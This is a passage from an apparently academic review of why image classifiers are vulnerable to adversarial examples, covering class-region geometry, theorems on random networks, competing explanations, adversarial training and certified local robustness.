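where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The 6 comes from comparing two random pixel values between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The first term adds this up over the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second covers the other d directions, where the random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid already extends a distance R towards it.

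For a CIFAR-10 image, with D = 3,072, the formula gives these distances:

| Dimensions (d) | Axis length (R) | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 22.6 |
| 1,500 | 16 or more | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 23 or more | 1.4 |
| 3,060 | 1 | 21.6 |

In the first three rows, more dimensions bring the class closer to a random image. The class in the last row has as many dimensions as the one in the third, but its axes are short, and it is almost as far away as a class with 20 dimensions. A high-dimensional class is close to everything only if it is also wide. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 around a single photograph has all 3,072 dimensions but is close to hardly any images.

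The researchers tested their idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, most of them trained to resist attacks. The networks with higher robust accuracy had classes with lower dimension, and random images had to move farther to reach them. The average squared distance was close to zero for the classes with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. That is above the formula's maximum of 3,072/6, or 512, so the formula is only a rough guide. The search stops at the first confident image it finds, so it gives an upper limit on the distance.

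In one of the most robust networks, which keeps 71 percent accuracy under attack, a few classes had dimensions between 80 and 140, and their samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. A network with 43 percent accuracy under attack had classes with dimensions from about 1,400 to 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable. The trend also appeared on ImageNet, where samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

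An attacker needs only to cross the nearest boundary, at any confidence, so these distances don't measure how large a change an attack requires. RobustBench allows changes of up to eight levels per channel on CIFAR-10, or a squared L2 distance of at most 3. Even the most robust networks make errors within that limit, although the confident region of a chosen class may be at a squared distance of several hundred. An appendix shows that the distance to the "truck" class is only slightly shorter from photographs than from random noise, so starting from noise doesn't explain the difference between several hundred and 3.

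### Does the starting noise create the dimension?

Each search starts from a different noise image and, in an ordinary network, needs to change it only slightly. The million samples are therefore nearly the same as the million noise images they started from. Because noise varies equally in every direction, the participation ratio of such a collection is close to the maximum regardless of the network.

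The study's appendices support this reading. For ordinary networks, the samples' variances cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083). Fine and coarse patterns are about equally strong in the samples, as in white noise.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased when there are too few samples. For pure noise in D dimensions, N samples give a ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and about 130,800 for ImageNet images, almost exactly the values measured for ordinary networks. A million noise images would have given these results without any network. The same problem arises inside transformers, where *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that evenly spread noise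 pulls the ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

A critical blog post reports a test that started instead from images of a single uniform colour. The participation ratio was about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 13. Uniform colours have three degrees of freedom (red, green and blue), so here too the ratio seems to reflect the starting images. The test was informal, but its result agrees with the arithmetic.

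For an ordinary network, nearly every noise image is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and to one for every other class. The short distances show this directly, and the dimension adds little evidence. The link between dimension and distance does not independently confirm the theory, because a search that moves a shorter distance leaves more of the noise in place and so produces a higher participation ratio.

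An older method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), starts from a training image of another class instead of from noise. It allows changes only along d randomly chosen directions and increases d until a search can reach the target class with 50 percent confidence. In a D-dimensional space, a random flat slice with d dimensions generally meets a flat set only if the set has at least D − d dimensions, so the method takes D − d as the dimension of the class. For CIFAR-10 networks, this was more than 3,000 out of 3,072.

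This makes the high dimension more credible but less remarkable. The theorem behind the method measures how much of the view from the starting image the class takes up, so a class that is wide or close gets a high dimension. A linear classifier with two classes would also give a high dimension, because almost any line through an image eventually crosses a flat boundary if pixel values have no limits.

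### Are the human and machine figures comparable?

The network's figure covers every image it would confidently call a cat, but the human figure covers only photographs of cats. People also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so strictly speaking the set of all images people would call a cat also has the full dimension. In the blog post, both estimators gave about 250 for photographs with added noise that left their subjects recognisable.

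The figure for photographs is also uncertain. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 ± 30 for single CIFAR-10 classes, while the 2026 study reported about 10. The lower figure seems more plausible for raw pixels, because a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation among small photographs. But if 260 were right, the most robust networks would already have reached the dimension of photographs.

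Other results in the 2026 appendices show that matching the number of dimensions wouldn't be enough. The researchers compared the main directions of variation in a network's samples with those in photographs of the same class. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly better than chance. These networks' classes have fewer dimensions than those of ordinary networks, but most of the remaining dimensions aren't the ones along which photographs vary.

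### Does lower dimension make a network robust?

None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension of its classes. The researchers present this as a strength, since the trend appeared without anyone aiming for it. But it also means no experiment changed the dimension and then checked whether robustness changed. Training against attacks pushes wrong classes away from the training images, which could lower the measured dimension as a side effect.

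Earlier results follow a different pattern. Fort and colleagues compared networks of eleven widths, each trained from 15 random starts, and found that classes had higher dimension in networks that were more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur. More training data also raised the dimension. Tolerance of noise and resistance to attacks are different properties, so dimension could rise with one and fall with the other. In that case, greater robustness would not in general mean lower dimension.

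Random labels are another case that fits the theory poorly. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels had classes with lower dimension. If lower dimension were enough to protect a network, these networks should have been harder to attack, but Fort later found them easier to attack with a single change applied to many images (a multi-attack). Ensembles fit the theory better, since averaging several networks lowered the dimension and made multi-attacks less successful.

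### How one connected region can be close to everything

The studies of lines and paths found large connected class regions. In thousands of dimensions, such regions can still lie close to nearly every image, so that most images have both a "cat" region and a "truck" region nearby. In two or three dimensions, every class could be near every point only if the class regions were split into many scattered pieces.

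Ten planes through the mid-grey image, all at right angles to one another, divide the space of 224×224 images into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, regions. If each region has a different class, every class occupies exactly one region, which is connected and even convex.

A random noise image is typically about 0.29 from each plane, because that is the standard deviation of a uniform value between 0 and 1. The farthest region, on the opposite side of all ten planes, is about √10 × 0.29, or 0.91, away. Changing every channel by one level moves an image an L2 distance of 1.52, so a typical noise image has all 1,024 classes within that distance. By comparison, two noise images are about 158 apart.

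This example uses noise instead of photographs and ten planes instead of real boundaries, but it shows that a class can be close to everything without being split into many fragments or filling much of the space. Each class here fills less than a thousandth of it.

Real networks have regions that reach almost as far. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one photograph, such as a goose, and moved step by step towards another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement that lay along the gradient of the network's confidence in "goose", which kept that confidence nearly the same, and added a small correction for any drop. The final picture looked like the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

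They did this for about 1,000 photographs, each with five targets from other classes. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final pictures and the target photographs was about two levels per channel, and the largest change to any channel averaged about 12 levels. The straight line from the original photograph to the final picture stayed in the original class, with an average confidence of 96 percent. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the goose region as star-like, with arms reaching towards photographs of every other kind of object.

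Ordinary attacks don't reveal these arms. When an attack makes the classifier label a terrier photograph "goose", the straight line from the altered image to a real goose photograph usually passes through a stretch where confidence in "goose" is almost zero. Balasubramanian and colleagues found this in 1,000 pairs of images. Someone who looked only at that line might conclude that the altered image lies in a separate pocket of the goose region, but another picture that looks like the same terrier is connected to the goose photograph by a straight line inside that region.

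There are gaps between the arms. Across triangles formed by an original photograph and two of the final pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 56 percent confidence in the original class. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples averaged 83 percent, so its regions filled more of these triangles, even though robust networks had the lower dimensions in the 2026 measurements. The adversarially trained network's final pictures also differed more from their targets, by about seven levels per channel instead of two, and some showed faint traces of the original photograph.

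## Why do networks come out so sensitive?

Before training, a network has random weights, and its decision boundary already lies close to almost any image. Since 2020, researchers have proved this for a growing range of network designs. Their theorems provide a baseline for judging what training adds.

### Networks with random weights

The theorems cover networks with a single output, whose sign decides between two classes. For any image x with d channel values, nearly every random draw of the weights gives a network whose answer can be flipped by a change with an L2 size of a constant times ‖x‖/√d. Here ‖x‖ is the L2 distance from x to the all-zero image, and the constant depends on the network's design but not on d.

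The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square of the channel values, so it might be 0.5 for a photograph. If the constant factor is 1, a change of L2 size 0.5 is then enough to flip the answer at any resolution. Spread evenly, this change shifts each channel value by 2.3 levels in a 32×32 picture and by a third of a level in a 224×224 one. The pictures have L2 lengths of about 28 and 194, respectively.

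Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain where this distance comes from. Each hidden unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs. The network adds up the units' results with random plus and minus signs, then scales the total so that it doesn't grow with the number of units. For an image of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. If the output starts at 1 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, it reaches zero after a distance of 1, which is 1/√d of the image's length. The gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so one straight step is enough. This proves Goodfellow's linear argument for networks with random weights.

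The earliest of these theorems, from Daniely and Schacham's *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), applied only to networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues allowed wide hidden layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks. These proofs left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu ruled that out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) by showing that the network only has to be nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the image.

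Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that a nearby input can flip the answer, but its bound on the distance was larger than necessary, and it gave no way to find such an input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026), removed both limitations. It proved that one gradient step of the right length flips the answer with a probability of at least 95 percent.

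Their proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the image lies between −a and a.
2. The gradient at the image has a length of at least C.
3. Everywhere within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from the one at the image by at most C/3.

Here a and C are constants that don't grow with the image's size. If the output is positive, moving downhill from the image for a distance of 2a/C makes it negative. The gradient has a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 the whole way, so the output falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, and it started at a or less. With a = 2 and C = 1, the path has length 4 and the output falls by at least 2.67. A 224×224 image with a root-mean-square value of 1 has length 388, so the path is about 1% of that.

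The limit on how much the gradient changes takes the most work to prove. In a large image, no single entry of the gradient is big, so changes at individual units have little combined effect, as long as no layer stretches any direction too much. To limit the stretching, Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition, which splits a convolutional layer into many small parts that don't interact.

The theorem assumes that the weights are random, the number of layers is fixed, and no layer is much wider than the one before it. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it.

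The proof's most serious restriction is that it assumes random weights, because training can break the limit on gradient change. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured an average change of more than 250 percent, far above the one-third that the proof allows, so the proof doesn't apply to their networks.

Training seems to change the distance itself less. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28, so the theorem's distance is of order 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found a change of at most a few units that flipped the answer. A random network hasn't learned any classes, so changing its answer isn't a mistake. But if the sensitivity is there from the start, a trained network can be sensitive just because training failed to remove it.

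### How layers stretch small differences

Each layer's stretching multiplies that of the layers before it, so a deep network can easily become steep. Sixteen layers that each stretch a small difference by a factor of 1.3 can together stretch it by a factor of about 67. Some researchers measure this with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a quantity from the study of chaotic systems. It is the logarithm of the total stretch in the most stretched direction, divided by the number of layers.

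*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) maps this exponent for small trained networks with two inputs. The strongest stretching formed ridges along the decision boundary. These ridges were sharper in deeper networks and faded in wider ones. A 16-layer network for handwritten digits misclassified images with stronger stretching more often. When one attack turned a 9 into a 4, the stretching rose as the image approached the boundary and fell beyond it.

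These maps suggest that a classifier is steepest at its boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) shows that whether this is true depends on how the network was trained and which output one measures. The analysis covers two classes that form round Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. The best boundary is the plane midway between the centres. Below, r is the signed distance from that plane, and α is D/σ².

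With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the ideal difference between the two scores is αr, which has the same slope at the boundary as everywhere else. If the network instead minimises the squared error on targets of −1 and 1, the ideal output is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary and flattens on both sides. Storm's two-input networks used squared error, which is consistent with their ridges.

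With cross-entropy, the probabilities in this two-class model are still steepest at the boundary, but softmax causes this. In a symmetric three-class version, the probabilities are less sensitive on the boundary than just beside it wherever the two leading classes each have a probability below about 38 percent.

Steepness alone also doesn't determine how close the boundary is. For a nearly linear network, the distance is the margin divided by the steepness of the difference between the top two scores. In the cross-entropy model, this is αr/α = r for any α. Doubling every score doubles both the margin and the steepness, so the boundary doesn't move. Depth explains how a small step can change a network's scores a lot, but not why the boundary is so close to photographs. In the Gaussian model, the boundary is as far from both centres as it can be.

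### Directions the training images leave open

Photographs take up a tiny part of the d-dimensional space of possible images. A common model places them on a curved surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. Training checks the network's answers only on this surface, but a robust network must also be right in a layer around it that extends in all d dimensions.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how little of the space near the data the training images cover. Suppose training points lie on a regular grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet, and each is surrounded by a ball just large enough that the balls together cover the sheet. By their formula, the balls fill at most π/d of the layer of points within one ball radius of the sheet, where d is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space. With 3,072 dimensions, that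 is 0.1 percent. A method that guarantees the right answer only inside the balls therefore leaves almost the whole layer without a guarantee.

A network's random starting weights may determine how it responds to pixel changes in directions in which the training images don't vary. Each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by a combination of the training images. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value, apart from the effect of any penalty that shrinks all the weights.

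*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) turns this into a theorem. With m hidden units, of which k are active and push the output down, and ℓ unused directions out of d, a change of L2 size at most

8√2 × (output) × (m/k) × √(d/ℓ)

flips a positive output. The change points entirely out of the subspace, so the training images contain nothing like it. The limit tightens as the share of unused directions grows. But the proof needs far more unused directions than hidden units. With 100 units and 150,528 channel values, its condition requires about 67,000 of them.

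Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training first pulls the boundary towards the image surface until the two nearly coincide, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. Scores that change steeply at right angles to the surface make this easier, because even a shallow dimple can then put each image on the correct side. In this model, an attacker only has to move an image across a shallow dimple to change its predicted class. When the researchers tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training, the average distance from images to the boundary shrank in the early passes through the data and then levelled off.

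They also compared ordinary attacks with attacks restricted to the surface, which they estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The restricted attacks needed much larger changes. But by Fawzi's rule for semi-random noise, an attack confined to k random directions would also need a change about √(d/k) times as large.

| Images | Increase in distance when the attack stays on the surface | Increase expected for random directions |
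|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

For photographs, the network is about as sensitive to changes along the image surface as to changes in random directions. A classifier that had learned to respond only to the ways photographs vary would be most sensitive along the surface, so this is good evidence that networks fail to ignore the other directions. It is weak evidence for dimples, which should make the network far less sensitive along the surface than in random directions.

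The clearer support for dimples comes from artificial images on curved surfaces. There, the gradient step was 18 to 33 times as long as its component along the surface, compared with about 5 times for a random step. On a flat surface, the gradient step lay almost entirely within the surface. The flat-surface result is consistent with the theorem on flat subspaces, because flips can exist at right angles to a surface even when the shortest route to the boundary runs along it.

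Unused directions make errors possible but not inevitable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, still gives sensible answers away from the surface. In an example with two flat, parallel classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that it needs at least 2^(k/2) times fewer training images than a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls. For k = 20, that is 1,024 times fewer. A full explanation must therefore also cover why neural networks do so badly away from the surface, and random starting weights explain that only in simple cases.

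### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many adversarial changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the label. Photographs of cats, for example, may share faint patterns of this kind that people never notice. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features because a small change can erase them or replace them with the patterns of another class.

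In their best-known experiment, which Shamir and colleagues retell, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter every training picture slightly, so that the network took birds for cats, cats for deer, and so on. They then gave each altered picture its new, visibly wrong label and trained a fresh network on these pictures alone. Every picture that looked like a cat was now labelled "deer", yet the new network classified a large share of ordinary cat photographs as cats.

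If the new network had relied on what people see, it would have labeled those photographs as deer. It must have learned something from the small changes that also applies to unaltered pictures. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, and it also suggests why adversarial examples fool separately trained networks, since two networks that learn from the same pictures can pick up the same faint patterns.

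Shamir and colleagues offer another interpretation. In their model, the attack pushes birds up through the boundary around "cat" and pushes cats down through it. A new network trained on the shifted pictures with the shifted labels has to draw almost the same boundary again, so it classifies ordinary photographs well. On this interpretation, the small changes show where the old boundary was and needn't match any pattern in real photographs. Shamir and colleagues say the two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, and they admit that theirs doesn't yet explain why adversarial examples transfer between different network designs.

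*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study that poses a more direct problem for the features account. The study found that networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Non-robust features in the data may therefore cause some of the fragility, but they can't cause all of it.

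Even features that people would recognise can become fragile inside a network. If a layer represents more features than it has units, the features have to share units. Their directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so some of them overlap. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with "whiskers" by 0.05, and an attacker shifts each of them by only 0.1, always in the harmful direction. The network's reading of "whiskers" then shifts by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 2. Sharing could cause errors in this way, but the calculation doesn't measure how much of a real classifier's fragility comes from it.

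### Relying on too small a part of the image

Gao and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to what the network discards. They first object to explanations based on the gap between the random and chosen changes a classifier can withstand, because every classifier has such a gap, even the best possible one. In their example, the ideal classifier withstands random noise of a size proportional to d and chosen changes proportional to √d, while the neural network withstands random noise proportional to √d and chosen changes of a fixed size. The gap is a factor of √d for both, so it can't explain why the network is less robust.

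The example has d classes, each with a single image whose d values are independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 3,072, even the closest two images are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest image keeps its answer under any change to one of these images of up to about 39.

A network trained to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others must give each class a score of zero on 3,071 other images. If the score is a weighted sum, its weights must be at right angles to all those images, which leaves only one possible direction. The class's own image has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1, so the weights must be large to produce a score of 1. By the formula in Gao's proof, a change with a root-mean-square size of about 2 swaps the answer, compared with 39 for the nearest-image classifier.

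Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes. They extend the result to networks with several layers and to far more training points, and report that their predictions match experiments with trained networks, including ImageNet classifiers.

The weak point of this example is that it requires exact zeros. A classifier is right whenever the correct score is highest, and weights that use much more of the image could achieve that. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes in 3,072 dimensions, so the scores for the nine other classes leave many directions free. The example proves that a perfectly accurate network can have almost none of the robustness it could have, but experiments on real networks are needed to show whether ordinary training causes this in the same way.

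### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A network might also be steep because it lacks the capacity to be anything else. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant L of any network that fits its training data too well. For n training examples with d values each and a network with p parameters, it is roughly

L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

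Here σ² is the variation in the labels that can't be predicted from the inputs, and ε is how far the training error falls below σ². The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels smoothly takes about n × d parameters, about d times as many as it takes just to fit them.

The proof uses a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at most inputs, so any one such function has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

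The best evidence comes from an experiment on handwritten digits by Madry and colleagues, which Bubeck and Sellke cite. Networks trained to resist attacks went from about 10 to about 90 percent robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. The law suggests that between 1 and 10 million parameters are needed if the digits vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, while the traditional rule of one parameter per example gives only tens of thousands. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call the comparison "highly speculative".

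But ordinary networks are much steeper than the law requires. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so for a network with 11 million parameters √(nd/p) is about 3.7. On the law's scale, images have a length of about 1. Ignoring constants, an output with a slope of 3.7 can fall from 1 to 0 over about a quarter of an image's length. Actual worst-case perturbations on CIFAR-10 are about 1 percent of an image's length.

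The law also applies only to the function's steepest point in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data perfectly and still have an extremely small average squared slope, so the steepest points need not be near any photograph. Having enough parameters also doesn't make a network smooth, because ordinary training doesn't select the smoothest function that fits the data.

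Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the law's assumption about how the inputs are distributed, but their limit is only √(n/p). For the same CIFAR-10 network, that is about 0.07, which is too weak to rule out anything of interest. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

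### Does high dimension make fragility unavoidable?

Some theorems imply that no classifier could be less sensitive. Suppose images were random Gaussian points with a standard deviation of 1 in each channel of each pixel, and one class covered half of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least 97.7 percent of all points would lie within a distance of 2 of that class, whatever its shape. Even a class that covered only one point in 1,000 would lie within 3.1 of at least half of them. These distances are small, since a typical 224×224 image would have length 388. Nearly every point would therefore be close to a boundary, however well the classifier was trained.

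Daniely and Schacham report that Fawzi and colleagues proved results of this kind for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube, and that Shafahi and colleagues extended them to pictures produced by certain generative models.

People are the standard counterexample, because they recognise animals in photographs and invisible changes of one level per channel don't affect their answers. So a robust way of sorting photographs exists, at least for changes that small. Daniely and Schacham argue that adversarial examples are interesting because people solve the same task without them. The theorems are correct, so their assumptions must fail for photographs. Photographs don't fill the space evenly, and the empty regions between classes leave room for a boundary.

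The theorems also don't explain why a few gradient steps find the errors. Montanari and Wu point out that the geometry shows only that errors are nearby, and that searching thousands of dimensions for them could still be hopeless.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives a lower bound on the extra errors that attacks cause when pictures are ambiguous. It considers classes that blend into each other, so that the probability of "cat" changes gradually and can cross 50 percent. In the worst case, even a classifier that knows these probabilities exactly makes extra errors under attack.

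The extra errors shrink with the attack size r at a rate that depends on how smoothly the probability varies and how many images lie near 50 percent. In one case of the model, the extra error is proportional to r^0.75, so an attack 16 times smaller still causes an eighth as many extra errors. But the model assumes that images occur everywhere in the space, and it describes a clear panda less well than a blurred picture that could show either animal.

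### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training is the main practical remedy. At each training step, an attack searches for a worst-case perturbation of every picture in the batch, and the network learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. Bubeck and colleagues recall that networks trained against one-step attacks resisted those attacks but still failed against many-step attacks. Training against the stronger, many-step attacks gave better protection.

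The gains are large. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks keeps 71 percent accuracy when pixel values can change by up to eight levels per channel. On ImageNet, the better of the two Swin-B networks keeps 53 percent accuracy against changes of up to four levels, which reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero.

The same results count against several simple explanations. Adversarial training doesn't change the number of channels in an image, so high dimension alone can't explain why accuracy drops from 53 percent to zero without it. Parameter count alone can't explain the drop either, because the Swin-B network reaches 53 percent with 87.8 million weights, over a hundred times fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for a good robust ImageNet network. Their law could still hold, though, because 53 percent isn't good accuracy for clear photographs.

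Adversarial training has several costs:

- **Computation.** An attack with ten gradient steps needs ten extra passes through the network for every ordinary training pass, so training takes about eleven times as much work.
- **Data.** Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple Gaussian model, robust learning can take about √d times as many examples. For d = 3,072, that is a factor of 55.
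- **Accuracy on unaltered images.** CLIP lost ordinary accuracy when the attacks used in training were stronger. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, for some attack sizes in their model, the best possible ordinary accuracy rules out the best possible robustness.
- **Protection against other kinds of change.** Schott and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Madry's group had trained against L-infinity changes. Its accuracy fell to 35 percent under L2 attacks and to zero under attacks that changed only some of the pixels but changed them a lot.

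Some researchers blamed overfitting for the failure under other kinds of change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, because the best boundary depends on how one measures distance. If two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 2 in about 3,000 dimensions, the best boundary for L2 changes is midway between them, 0.5 from each. By their formula, the best boundary for L-infinity changes comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in L2 distance. A network that learned that boundary perfectly would be easy to fool with an L2 attack.

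### Which explanations conflict

Most of these accounts describe different stages of the same process, so several can be true together. Random weights make a network sensitive in nearly every direction, and training corrects this only in the directions where the training images vary. The theorem on flat subspaces combines these two accounts. The account based on stretching through the layers is compatible with both, since it describes how a network becomes steep in whichever directions it uses. The parameter-count law is a minimum requirement, so it can hold whatever the other causes of sensitivity are.

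Feature compression is compatible with the account based on unused directions. Gao and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to networks ignoring useful parts of the image, while Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute it to mistakes networks make away from the images. A network can do both at once, and ignoring useful evidence forces it to put larger weights on whatever is left.

Researchers disagree about the faint patterns in the relabelling experiment. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, ordinary photographs contain these patterns, and a robust network should learn to ignore them and lose some accuracy as a result. Gao and colleagues reply that such a pattern may be one piece of a larger, robust feature, in which case removing it would make a robust network harder to build. In the dimpled model, the attack mostly moves pictures in directions where photographs barely vary, so ignoring those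 directions should barely reduce accuracy.

If the inevitability theorems apply to photographs, they conflict with all the other accounts, because they imply that better training cannot fix the sensitivity. Human vision and the gains from adversarial training are both evidence that errors caused by changes of a few pixel levels are not inevitable. For larger changes, or for pictures that could belong to either class, some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable.

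## What can a guarantee of local robustness promise?

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under every attack tried, so a better attack can lower it. A certificate proves that no change to an image up to a stated size can flip the classifier's answer, including changes that no attack has found.

### What a certificate covers

A classifier is locally robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if it gives the same answer to every image x′ with

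‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for the L0, L2 or L-infinity size of the change. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, state the condition in terms of scores: the class with the highest score at x must also have the highest score at x′. A certificate proves this for one image, one distance and one way of measuring.

A second photograph of the same panda needs its own certificate, because it differs from the first by far more than ε. Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often new pictures of the same kind will receive a certificate.

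How distance is measured matters as much as the distance itself. Many papers report L2 certificates at 36/255. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that covers a one-level change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 channels. On a 224×224 photograph, if all channels change equally, it covers less than a tenth of a level in each. An L-infinity certificate of one level covers a one-level change to every channel, but it guarantees an L2 radius of only 1/255, because a longer change could fall entirely on one channel.

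Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. A program that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust at every image and every distance, and a network that labels a panda as a gibbon with high confidence may also be robust at that image. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network labels it correctly and has a robustness certificate for it.

A certificate can also help someone who has only the altered picture. If an attacker changed the original by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered picture. A certificate covering every image within ε of the altered picture therefore proves that the classifier would have given the original the same answer.

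### Why a useful classifier can't be robust everywhere

No classifier that uses two labels can be locally robust at every input, whatever positive distance the guarantee covers. If one were, no step of that length in the earlier walk from a cat picture to a dog picture could change the label, so the classifier would still label the dog picture "cat".

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by adding an "abstain" answer. They call a network globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different class labels. A change from "cat" to "abstain" doesn't count as a violation.

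To decide whether to abstain, the network calculates how much each rival class could gain on the leading class if the image changed by up to a distance ε, and adds that amount to the rival's score. If any rival then overtakes the leader, the network abstains. If the network gives an image a label, an attacker who changes that image by no more than ε can make the network abstain but can't make it give a different label.

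The abstaining zone has a minimum width. Suppose the network answers only where it has a certificate for ε, and it answers "cat" at one image and "dog" at another. These images must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and the underlying classifier would have to give it both labels. Clear photographs of cats and dogs are much farther apart than that, so the minimum width alone rules out few correct answers. More are lost when the network abstains on images that it labels correctly but can't certify.

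### Dividing the margin by the steepness

The simplest certificates use a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the cat score leads the dog score by 3, and this lead can never change by more than 30 per unit of L2 distance. After a move of length r, the lead is at least 3 − 30r, which stays positive until r reaches 0.1. In general,

certified radius = margin / Lipschitz constant of the margin.

An L2 radius of 0.1 covers a one-level change to any 650 channels of a CIFAR-10 picture, but not to all 3,072, because that larger change has an L2 size of 0.22.

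With more than two classes, one repeats the division for each competing class and takes the smallest result as the radius. That result may come from a class other than the runner-up. If "truck" trails "cat" by 4 and that lead can change by up to 50 per unit of distance, "truck" limits the radius to 0.08.

Luo describes a method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that uses this calculation during training. It adds √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the distance to certify and L is an upper limit on the steepness of the whole list of scores. The training loss then stays high until the correct class's score exceeds every other score by enough to certify that distance.

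Finding a limit close to the true constant is difficult. Multiplying the limits for AlexNet's layers gave about 790,000, which is far too high to guarantee that the answer stays the same when even one channel changes by one level. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building a network from steps that can't increase distances. Most of these steps multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers and so preserves distances. The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which can shrink a distance but never increase it.

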